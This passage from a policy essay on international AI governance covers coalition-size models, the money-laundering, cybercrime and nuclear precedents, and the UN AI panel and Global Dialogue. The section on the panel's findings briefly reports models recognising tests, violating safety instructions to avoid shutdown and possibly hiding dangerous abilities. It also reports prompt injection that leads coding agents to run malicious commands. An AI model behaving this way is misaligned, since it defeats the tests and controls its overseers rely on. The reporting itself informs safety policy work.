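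Beijing says its talks with Washington are compatible with a central role for the United Nations. On 28 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue marked a shift towards the American approach and whether it was a sufficient framework for global governance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and called the dialogue an "important pathway", but did not say it would be sufficient.

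The United States can easily reject global governance and still hold a dialogue with China while the dialogue covers only warnings and exchanges of views. If Washington and Beijing agreed on rules for testing models, China would probably want to bring them to the United Nations. Other members might then object, as Xue Lan does, to a few powerful countries deciding the rules for everyone. Washington might refuse to take the rules there at all, because doing so would be the drift towards global governance that Kratsios warned about.

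## Whether small groups agree on more and whether outsiders join later

Supporters of starting with allies and supporters of a US–China agreement both expect a few governments to agree on stricter rules than 193 could, and others to join later. Political scientists have examined these predictions, mostly for trade and environmental treaties. Governments have used small groups against money laundering, cybercrime and the spread of nuclear weapons. China eventually joined the groups on money laundering and nuclear exports, but it backed a rival United Nations treaty on cybercrime.

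### Why more members might mean weaker rules

The broader–deeper trade-off is the claim that an agreement with more members must demand less of each. An agreement is deep if its members have to change their behavior a lot. If a government that wants weak rules joins the negotiations, the others may have to weaken everyone's rules to keep it from leaving.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the claim that smaller groups agree on stricter rules with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. They range from state 1, which wants the strictest limit, to state 11, which wants the loosest, and they set a single limit by simple majority vote. The middle member's preference wins, because a majority would reject anything stricter or looser. If all eleven states vote, they adopt the limit that state 6 wants. If only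 states 1 to 5 form a group, they adopt the much stricter limit that state 3 wants. But the other six can then pollute as much as before, so the water might end up dirtier than if all eleven had adopted state 6's limit.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) studied how the order in which states join an agreement affects the result. Gilligan quotes their conclusion that large agreements that start small "will tend to become deeper in a cooperative sense" than those that start large. On this view, the committed states should begin alone and admit other states as those states become more willing to cooperate.

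Downs and colleagues assume a two-thirds majority. Under that rule, the eleven states can end up with a much stricter limit if the strictest ones start alone, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose their preferences are evenly spaced, from state 1, the strictest, to state 11, and the members change the limit one step at a time. If all eleven start together with a very loose limit, they need eight votes to tighten it. They can get as far as the limit state 8 wants, because only seven states want to go further. If states 1 to 5 start alone, they need four votes and stop at the limit state 4 wants. The other six can then join without weakening it, because loosening the limit would take eight votes and only the seven states from 5 to 11 would vote for that.

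This works only if the latecomers join. State 11 would have to accept a limit far stricter than it wants, and nobody can make it sign. Gilligan raises this problem for voting models in general. A district that loses a vote in a national legislature still has to obey the law, but a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it, or sign and cheat. Proposals for an AI coalition therefore offer chips and market access to those who join.

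### When members can accept different obligations

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule. Suppose two states want clean water and a third doesn't much care. The third wants to keep its own pollution high, but it gains nothing if the other two pollute more. All three are better off if the first two accept strict limits and the third accepts a looser limit that is still below its current pollution level.

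In his model, each state *i* chooses how much to pollute, *xᵢ*. It has a preferred level for itself, *zᵢ*, and would like everyone else to pollute nothing. Its welfare is

*Uᵢ* = −(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² − Σ *xⱼ*²,

where the sum covers all the other states. The first term is the cost to the state of moving away from the level it prefers, and the second is the harm it suffers from the others' pollution. Because both terms are squared, a state's first small cut costs it very little, and a cut by a heavy polluter helps the others more than an equal cut by a light one.

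One state, picked at random, proposes a list of members and a separate pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and the bargaining continues, perhaps with a different proposer. If a state cheats after they have all agreed, the members punish it by going back to their old pollution levels for a set period.

In Gilligan's example, four states would each pollute 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would pollute 2. The table compares a treaty among the four with one among all five.

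| Agreement | State that proposes it | Each of three other states | Heavy polluter | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Four states, without the heavy polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| All five states | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the heavy polluter joins, the three ordinary members cut their pollution further. The heavy polluter's cut helps them so much that the proposer can ask more of them and they will still sign. The proposer takes part of the gain by polluting slightly more.

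But the heavy polluter would prefer to stay outside. Its welfare is −0.55 if the other four cut emissions without it and −0.74 if it joins them. It signs only because, in the model, its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect before every relevant state has ratified them. If a group of allies went ahead without China, China could stay outside while the others acted, which the model rules out. It would be safer if American companies stopped releasing dangerous models, whether or not it put limits on its own. The allies could make their restraint conditional on China's, but then China could keep their companies unregulated by refusing.

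How well Gilligan's reply applies to AI depends on the rule. Governments could accept different schedules for inspecting laboratories or reporting accidents. But a ban on releasing models that help people build biological weapons would lose much of its value if one member could release such a model, because people in every other country might be able to use it. Partial cuts in pollution help because pollution adds up, but a single dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Gilligan expects the trade-off to return when members have to follow one policy, as with the euro, whose members share a single money supply. Before the euro was created, there was talk of letting a "hard core" of European countries adopt it first.

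Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a uniform agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same terms, whatever its costs of complying. Bilateral deals can be tailored to each state, but governments have to negotiate many more of them.

Later research doesn't settle the question for AI. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the simple trade-off between depth and participation "probably misleading", because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, because its members want different things. They don't expect it in follow-up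 agreements.

Supporters of starting small can also cite *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, which models how a small coalition can grow large over time. In its model, narrow agreements are deep and long-lasting, while broad ones are shallow and short-lived. But the paper concerns shared benefits that build up gradually, such as slowing climate change, whereas somebody can copy an AI model overnight.

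Members' actions can also differ from their promises. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, therefore measures depth by how much more the system's members trade with one another rather than by the wording of their agreements. An AI agreement could similarly have very demanding rules and change almost nothing in AI laboratories.

### An invented example with ten states

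In this invented example, ten states prefer rules of strictness 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Each group decides by consensus, so it adopts the lowest strictness that any member prefers. Protection equals the strictness of the rules multiplied by the share of the world's frontier AI they cover. The first five states have 60% of frontier AI, the sixth has 35%, and the other four have 5% between them.

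| Members | Strictness | Share covered | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five states | 6 | 60% | 3.6 |
| All ten states | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| First six states, from the start | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| First five states, joined later by a sixth that now prefers 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.85 |

Starting with six states is better than starting with five, and either is much better than starting with ten. The sixth state has so much frontier AI that the others should accept slightly weaker rules to include it. Including the last four would weaken the rules a lot and add very little frontier AI.

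The last row shows what could go wrong if the first five leave the sixth out. Suppose exclusion makes the sixth less cooperative, so that it would later accept only a strictness of 3. Admitting it would then reduce protection from 3.6 to 2.85, so the five would do better to remain without it. They gain from admitting it later only if it will still accept a strictness of at least about 3.8, which is 3.6 divided by 0.95.

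Late entry would do much less damage if states could accept different obligations. If the first five kept their rules at 6 and the sixth followed rules of 3, protection would be 6 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.35 = 4.65, almost as good as including the sixth state from the start. The other four could also join at the levels they preferred without weakening anyone else's rules.

The result also depends heavily on the sixth state's share. If the sixth state had only 15%, roughly China's share of AI computing power, and the first five had the 80% or so that the United States and the European Union hold, the five would reach 6 × 0.80 = 4.8 alone and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 with the sixth. Including it would make almost no difference. This supports the allied-first case, but only if the United States is one of the strict states. Its government currently rejects global rules on AI, so the allies might have to settle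 on a low number even before considering China.

The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Every member complies, so the group doesn't need to verify anything.
- Frontier AI outside the agreement counts as completely unprotected, although a state outside it might have good laws of its own.
- Exclusion can only make the sixth state less cooperative. Supporters of the allied-first approach expect the reverse.
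- Protection rises smoothly with coverage, but an uncontrolled system in the last 5% could still harm everyone.

### Three precedents

Earlier agreements give some evidence on whether exclusion makes outsiders more or less willing to cooperate.

| Subject | How it began | How it grew | What important outsiders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force, 1989: the G7, the European Commission and eight other countries | About 40 members, with regional bodies that apply its standards elsewhere | Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007 |
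| Cybercrime | Budapest Convention, 2001: drafted by Council of Europe members, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States | 82 parties by July 2026 | Russia proposed a UN convention, which both Russia and China signed in 2025 |
| Nuclear controls | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968, open to every state; Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975, with seven members | About 190 parties to the treaty and 48 members of the group | China joined the treaty in 1992 and the group in 2004; India has joined neither |

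### Money laundering: outsiders adopted the club's rules

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in Paris because they worried that criminals were moving money through their banks. They brought in the European Commission and eight other countries, according to LatestLaws. In 1990 the task force issued forty recommendations for governments and banks.

The founders of the Financial Action Task Force wanted its rules to spread much further than its membership. UIA's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organizations, lists among its aims a "limited increase in membership" and closer work with regional bodies and non-member countries. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the task force's recommendations, about five times as many as are members.

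Members of the task force assess themselves every year and periodically let a team of experts evaluate them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises the US Congress. The task force cannot enforce its guidelines, but it can suspend a member that fails to comply in time.

The Financial Action Task Force has also influenced countries outside its membership. In June 2000 it listed 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia. It asked its members to have their banks examine business with those places more closely, making it slower and more expensive. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member the next year.

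China joined by a different route, since the task force never put it on the list. *FATF invite for China*, a news report, describes its first appearance as an observer, in February 2005. Many specialists regarded China as a haven for money launderers, but the task force's officials had decided to engage with it. Before attending, China promised to carry out the recommendations, undergo an evaluation and take an active part in the work. It became a full member in 2007. Its banks were expanding abroad and needed foreign regulators to trust them, and the government probably also wanted help tracing money that corrupt officials had taken out of the country.

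This is the most encouraging precedent for the allied-first approach. A group of mostly rich democracies wrote the rules, and two powerful outsiders accepted them even though they hadn't helped draft the original version. But China took 18 years to join, and compliance has been weaker in practice than in law. The task force's evaluators score a country's laws and their results separately, and the scores for results are usually much lower.

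An AI coalition would probably have less influence over China. A bank that can't do business in dollars struggles to operate internationally, but a Chinese AI developer has a huge market at home and can offer its models free to users abroad. The task force also gave China a seat after it agreed to meet the standards, and a coalition that intends to keep China behind in AI can't offer it the same bargain.

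Membership has also been less secure since the task force suspended Russia in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. The suspension may have been justified, but a government deciding whether to join a Western-led AI body could conclude that following the rules would not guarantee its seat.

### Cybercrime: a club treaty and a UN treaty

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to outlaw offenses such as hacking and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a state that did not help negotiate the convention can join if it first shows that it has suitable laws or a draft of them and the existing parties then agree to invite it. New parties can help negotiate later additions, but they have to accept the original text as it stands.

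Many governments have accepted these terms. By July 2026, 37 of the 82 parties were outside Europe, and another 13 states had been invited to join. The promotional leaflet says members get quicker access to evidence held abroad and priority for training.

The convention has also influenced countries that never joined. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that about 85% of states have drawn on the convention's structure or concepts in their own laws. The figure comes from the Council of Europe, which has an interest in a high number, and borrowing a definition is much easier than sharing evidence. Still, supporters of allied AI standards hope for this kind of copying.

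Russia, China and India stayed out. Russia belonged to the Council of Europe when the Council drew up the convention and could have signed, but it objected to a provision that sometimes allows investigators in one country to obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government. China had no part in the drafting. India has long complained that it was asked to accept a treaty it had not helped to write.

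Russia initiated the alternative to the Budapest Convention, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 2024, after five years of negotiations. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026), a supporter of the convention stresses that Indonesia represented the Asia-Pacific group in the talks and served as rapporteur of the negotiating committee. Indonesia could not have had a similar role in the Budapest Convention, because its text was already finished.

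According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the UN cybercrime convention at the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports 95 signatures but only three ratifications by early November 2026. The convention needs 40 parties to take effect, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, so it does not yet bind anyone, although it collected more signatures in about a year than the Budapest Convention gained parties in 25 years.

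The two treaties divide countries into rival blocs less than their history suggests. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Britain, France and the European Union as signatories, along with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also lists 18 of the Budapest Convention's 37 non-European parties. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, an article by FIRE, an American free-speech group.

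The Budapest Convention also kept growing despite the UN negotiations. The Council of Europe's *Milestones* lists 13 states that joined between May 2022 and April 2026, including Brazil. Kazakhstan signed the UN convention in 2025 and handed over its ratification of the Budapest Convention in October 2026, according to the Kazakh outlet Lifenews.

By writing first, the fairly small group that founded the Budapest Convention supplied much of the language for the UN cybercrime treaty, which it had not wanted. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* says the UN treaty largely mirrors the older convention's definitions but has a broader scope.

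The broader–deeper trade-off, which predicts that more members will mean weaker obligations, describes what happened next poorly, although some governments did weaken theirs. Qatar ratified the UN convention but does not consider itself bound by three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Vietnam declared that the convention would not take effect directly in its law. These exceptions are a version of the different obligations that Gilligan describes, except that each government chose its own instead of negotiating them with the others.

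But critics of the UN convention mostly worry that it gives governments too much power. FIRE objects that countries could use it to request data about anyone accused of a "serious" crime, meaning one punishable by at least four years in prison. In some countries, that includes criticizing the government. The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of any crime, so much of the UN convention's additional danger comes from having more authoritarian members.

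Some governments already want to add offenses to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia has proposed a longer list of new offenses, covering extremism and "historical content". The European Union and Norway want any additions to be narrow, while Britain and New Zealand say states should first show a gap in existing law. Governments still have not agreed on how campaigners and other outside groups may take part in the conference that will review the convention.

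In this dispute, China and Russia want more prohibitions than the democracies do, while the democracies want more protection for the people those prohibitions would affect. Their positions therefore don't fit on a single scale of strictness like the one in the invented example. A universal body on AI safety might have the same problem, especially if "safety" came to include control over models' output about politics.

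Two overlapping treaties do little harm in police work, because investigators can use whichever one both countries have joined. Two sets of limits on frontier AI would be more dangerous if a developer could choose the weaker set. Cybercrime treaties also mainly target criminals whom most governments want to catch. Governments would have less reason to cooperate on frontier AI, because an agreement would restrict companies they want to succeed.

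### Nuclear controls: nearly everyone in the treaty, few in the suppliers' group

Nuclear controls began with two rivals rather than a group of allies. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries then bargained over the text, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Supporters of a US–China agreement want something similar for AI, with the two main rivals agreeing first and inviting everyone else afterwards.

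The treaty gives its members very different obligations. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The others give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections and have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections, and a smaller board within it oversees much of the work. Nearly every state joined this unequal bargain, which fits Gilligan's claim that a broad agreement doesn't have to treat all its members alike.

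The inequality also kept some countries out. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and Pakistan and Israel stayed out too. Brazil and Argentina made similar complaints for decades but joined in the 1990s, after they ended their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's sites. China and France, which were allowed to keep their weapons, did not join until 1992. North Korea joined, built weapons anyway, and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

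India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed a gap in export controls, because India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They were included because they could sell the technology, even though they were not all allies. France took part although it had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

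The small group has tightened its rules much more easily than the treaty's members could rewrite theirs. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, the suppliers agreed to require inspections of all nuclear activities in most countries that bought from them. Some developing countries complained that a cartel was restricting technology the treaty gave them a right to, but the suppliers could refuse a sale without the buyer's agreement.

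States joined the group partly to influence the conditions of trade and to show that they were responsible suppliers. But admitting more states has made decisions harder, because the group works by consensus and each new member can block later applicants. The group exempted India from some of its restrictions in 2008 after pressure from the United States, but China has opposed India's request for membership, arguing that members should belong to the treaty. China has also kept building reactors in Pakistan. It says it agreed to build them before it joined the group, which other members have disputed. Downs and colleagues hoped to avoid this kind of dilution by admitting states only when they were ready.

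The nuclear precedent suggests that universal rules and a small suppliers' group can work together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out what nearly all states may do, and the suppliers' group makes the treaty harder to evade, though both have flaws. Governments could similarly attach safety conditions to the sale of advanced AI chips.

A trained model is much harder to control than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and thieves have to move it physically, but someone who steals a model can copy it and send it abroad in hours. Many countries also gave up nuclear weapons because the United States or the Soviet Union promised to defend them, and nobody has offered a comparable guarantee to countries that limit their AI.

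The suppliers' group has another limitation that would matter even more for AI. It controls what its members sell to others, but not the weapons its nuclear-armed members build. A chip suppliers' group that copied it could deny chips to a careless developer abroad, but would not limit the American companies that train most of the world's frontier models.

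## What the United Nations process has produced

Since August 2025, the United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments. The panel published its first report in July 2026, and the governments met for the first time a few days later. The report is a serious account of what could go wrong with frontier AI, but the meeting added very little on that subject.

### How the General Assembly set up the two bodies

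Governments promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The founding text for both is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the United States let it pass.

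The Assembly gave the panel a narrow job. Its 40 members review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, then summarize it in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Assembly did not ask them to test models, and its resolution does not require companies or governments to give them information. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI, so the human control of military decisions that Bessent described in November is outside their remit.

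Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the developing countries' negotiating bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people to the Assembly, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

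Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, reviewed more than 2,600 candidates with the UN's technology office, and the Assembly appointed Guterres's 40 choices in February 2026. This time the United States objected. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that the American delegate called the selection "nontransparent" and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no authority, so the second complaint is hard to apply to it. The first is fairer, because holding an open call does not make clear how three UN bodies narrowed the candidates to 40.

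The United States, China and Germany each have two members on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each. Eight members come from African countries. The United States and China together have only a tenth of the seats, although they have most of the world's AI computing power. This imbalance matters much less on a panel that weighs evidence than it would in a body that votes on rules.

The Assembly provided no new money. It told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute, as long as the contributions were public. The panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy. It says the panel could not have done its work without them, but does not say how much each gave.

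### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It had about three months, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six or seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for outside experts to review the drafts thoroughly. The AI panel's members broadly agree with the preliminary report without endorsing every point. The panel plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

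The report covers seven areas: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Frontier AI safety is therefore a fairly small part of it. On safety, the panel concludes that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less informative. A model may have memorized the answers to a published test during training, and many tests are now too easy to show which of the best models is most capable.

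The harder problem is that some models can recognize when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, models have also violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A model that can do both might hide a dangerous ability during a test, so a regulator who saw a reassuring result would not know whether the model lacked the ability or had concealed it. This problem affects every proposal that requires models to pass a test before release, whichever institution writes the test.

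The panel is most worried about AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and the panel says cases where they do not are accumulating. Outsiders can also turn agents against their users. Attackers hid instructions in documents or code that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

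The panel points out that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. Nobody has yet turned "human oversight" into a requirement an inspector could measure, such as how quickly a person must be able to stop an agent or undo what it has done.

The panel has concrete evidence on cyberattacks. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found flaws that experts had missed for decades. One of these flaws was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel is less certain about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise these weapons require, but the panel does not think scientists can yet say how large the danger is.

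Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, put the overall conclusion more strongly in a statement that the United Nations released with the report. He said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users.

Little of this was new to specialists, since the panel's job is to summarize existing research. The group that agreed on it is unusual, with members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel broadly supporting the same account of why safety tests are unreliable. They serve as individuals, so their governments have not accepted the findings, but a diplomat would find it hard to dismiss the findings as Western or Chinese propaganda.

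The panel is less able to keep up with events. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the month the report came out. According to Tanner and colleagues, the briefs planned before the next annual report cover the environment, child safety and how well existing governance tools work. The panel can add one on agents, which would be the obvious choice after that attack.

### Advice without recommendations

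The co-chairs had little choice but to leave out policy recommendations, since the Assembly had asked for non-prescriptive reports. The panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

In practice, the panel's report mixes evidence with advice. The panel writes that companies need legal incentives to make safer systems and that rules on liability and incident reporting must take account of agents. It also says that quick international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. But it does not say what the standards should require or how dangerous a model must be before a government should block it, and its report contains no draft rule for governments to vote on.

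The panel also describes the AI summits, the network of safety institutes and similar forums as each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It calls a UN platform for regular talks among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and presents it as complementary to the other forums. This shouldn't count for much in the argument over who should lead, because the panel says it starts from the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and readers who doubt that premise have no reason to accept a conclusion based on it.

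Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden raise a more general objection in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that its preliminary report leaves unclear how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates that independence.

Every member of the panel has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who helped with the drafting answer to the panel on content. But members could keep this promise and still own shares in an AI company or hope for a job at one. The list of members at the front of the report gives their countries but not their employers, so readers can't tell from it whether any member works for a company the report discusses. Tucker and colleagues' criticism is about what the panel has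 shown and is not evidence that anybody influenced the findings. Publishing each member's disclosures next to their name would answer much of the criticism and take almost no effort.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Both country counts are much higher than the number of signatories at any of the four AI summits. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty.

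One of the co-chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, had hoped that Geneva would be "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. But the Assembly had only asked the two co-chairs to write a summary of the meeting. It had not asked governments to sign anything, so their attendance does not show that they agreed with the summary.

The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

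- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects, so governments must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Everyone involved must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and above all protect children.
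- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place to bring governments and others together.

None of these is specifically about frontier AI. The omission is more striking because the United Nations (2026) had announced safe and trustworthy AI as one of the programme's four themes, alongside AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, and human rights. The co-chairs found convergence on the other three themes but listed nothing comparable on safety, although the panel had presented its findings on the first day.

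Some outside advisers had hoped for more. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap with six outcomes, beginning with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. Such a framework would have given governments a common way to judge test results. The co-chairs' four points do not mention it even as a goal, although the framework itself was probably too much to expect from a two-day meeting without a negotiated text.

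Guterres did not concentrate on frontier AI either. In Geneva he called for a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries, renewable energy for all data centers by 2030 and controls on autonomous weapons. In November he proposed common rules on frontier AI.

Tanner and colleagues summarize a private discussion in which several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. These participants also credited the panel with moving the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would come next.

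### Governments put capacity-building first

Before Geneva, the organizers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

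This matters to anyone who wants the United Nations to lead on safety, because only governments vote there. Researchers and campaigners can attend the Dialogue and send in papers, but a UN safety agreement would need the support of governments, the one group that gave priority to something else. Governments would probably want benefits in return for accepting limits, so negotiators would have to find money as well as agree on rules. Safety could also gradually drop out of the talks, much as it did between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. The resolution allows for this because it lists safe AI first among the Dialogue's subjects but gives the Dialogue the broader purpose of supporting development and closing digital divides.

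The ranking is only rough evidence. ITU announced the order of priorities without scores, so safety might have been a close second. The groups also chose whether to take part, and the "governments" group combines countries that have frontier developers with countries that have none. A government with no frontier company to regulate could be very worried about frontier AI and still ask first for something it can use.

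Capacity-building, governments' first priority, can also serve safety, which is everyone else's, if governments spend the money on people who can test models. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It suggests that national and regional safety institutes, and placements for regulators' technical staff, could help. But the Assembly's description of capacity-building mentions access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, not testing. More computers would help a country develop AI but wouldn't help it judge whether a model is safe.

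### One more meeting, little money and a new Secretary-General

Nothing the panel or the Dialogue produces is binding. A government could ignore the panel's warnings about agents, or a company could refuse to let outsiders test its models, without breaking any promise.

The Dialogue may not last long either. The Assembly scheduled only two meetings, of up to two days each, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during its session that opens in September 2027. The panel members' terms run until early 2029. If the Assembly lets the Dialogue lapse, the panel will lose the meeting at which it is supposed to present its reports.

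The funding is just as uncertain. The panel depends on three governments and a foundation, and could run short of money if one of them had other priorities. The Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel, so its inclusiveness depends partly on donors. This funding may be enough to produce an annual report, but it would not pay for a UN laboratory to test frontier models, and the panel itself warns that realistic tests are expensive to build.

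The process has also depended heavily on Guterres. He recommended the panel's members, his technology envoy coordinates its secretariat, and he has pressed governments to act on its findings. He leaves office five months before the New York session, and his successor could reasonably decide that wars or the UN's own budget need attention first.

### The case for evidence and meetings before rules

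Supporters of the process think it is too early to judge it by the rules it has produced. The moderator of one event argued that shared norms, standards and meetings such as the Dialogue can give direction "while regulation follows", according to a write-up by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups. The European Union made a similar point in Geneva, saying that the talks should rest on a credible, independent scientific baseline, which would make it easier to cooperate and avoid a race to the bottom.

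Assessing the science before negotiating has a good precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. Countries that disagree about the facts have trouble stating what they are bargaining over, and the AI panel has given them all the same starting point.

But the first climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol, the first agreement that did, took effect only in 2005. Governments may not have that much time to respond to AI. The convention came two years after the first climate assessment. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years.

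The panel's findings also give governments a reason not to wait. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act on it. When Guterres launched the report, he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The reply is therefore more convincing if it doesn't require evidence to come first. Resolution 79/325 doesn't prevent governments from writing provisional rules now, in whatever group is willing, and revising them as the panel reports.

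The New York session will be a better test of the UN than Geneva was. Its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These would still not be binding, but governments would have to settle the wording themselves instead of leaving it to two ambassadors. They could, for example, agree that independent experts should test frontier models before release. If they leave frontier AI out again, any rules based on the panel's evidence will probably have to come from somewhere else.

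## What Western-led and allied bodies have produced

The United Nations has summarized the evidence on frontier AI but has not tested a model. Members of a network that the United States founded with nine partners have run three joint tests and learned a good deal about how hard such testing is. They have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back, and the other bodies that the United States and its allies have set up have not settled that question either.

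### The network of safety institutes

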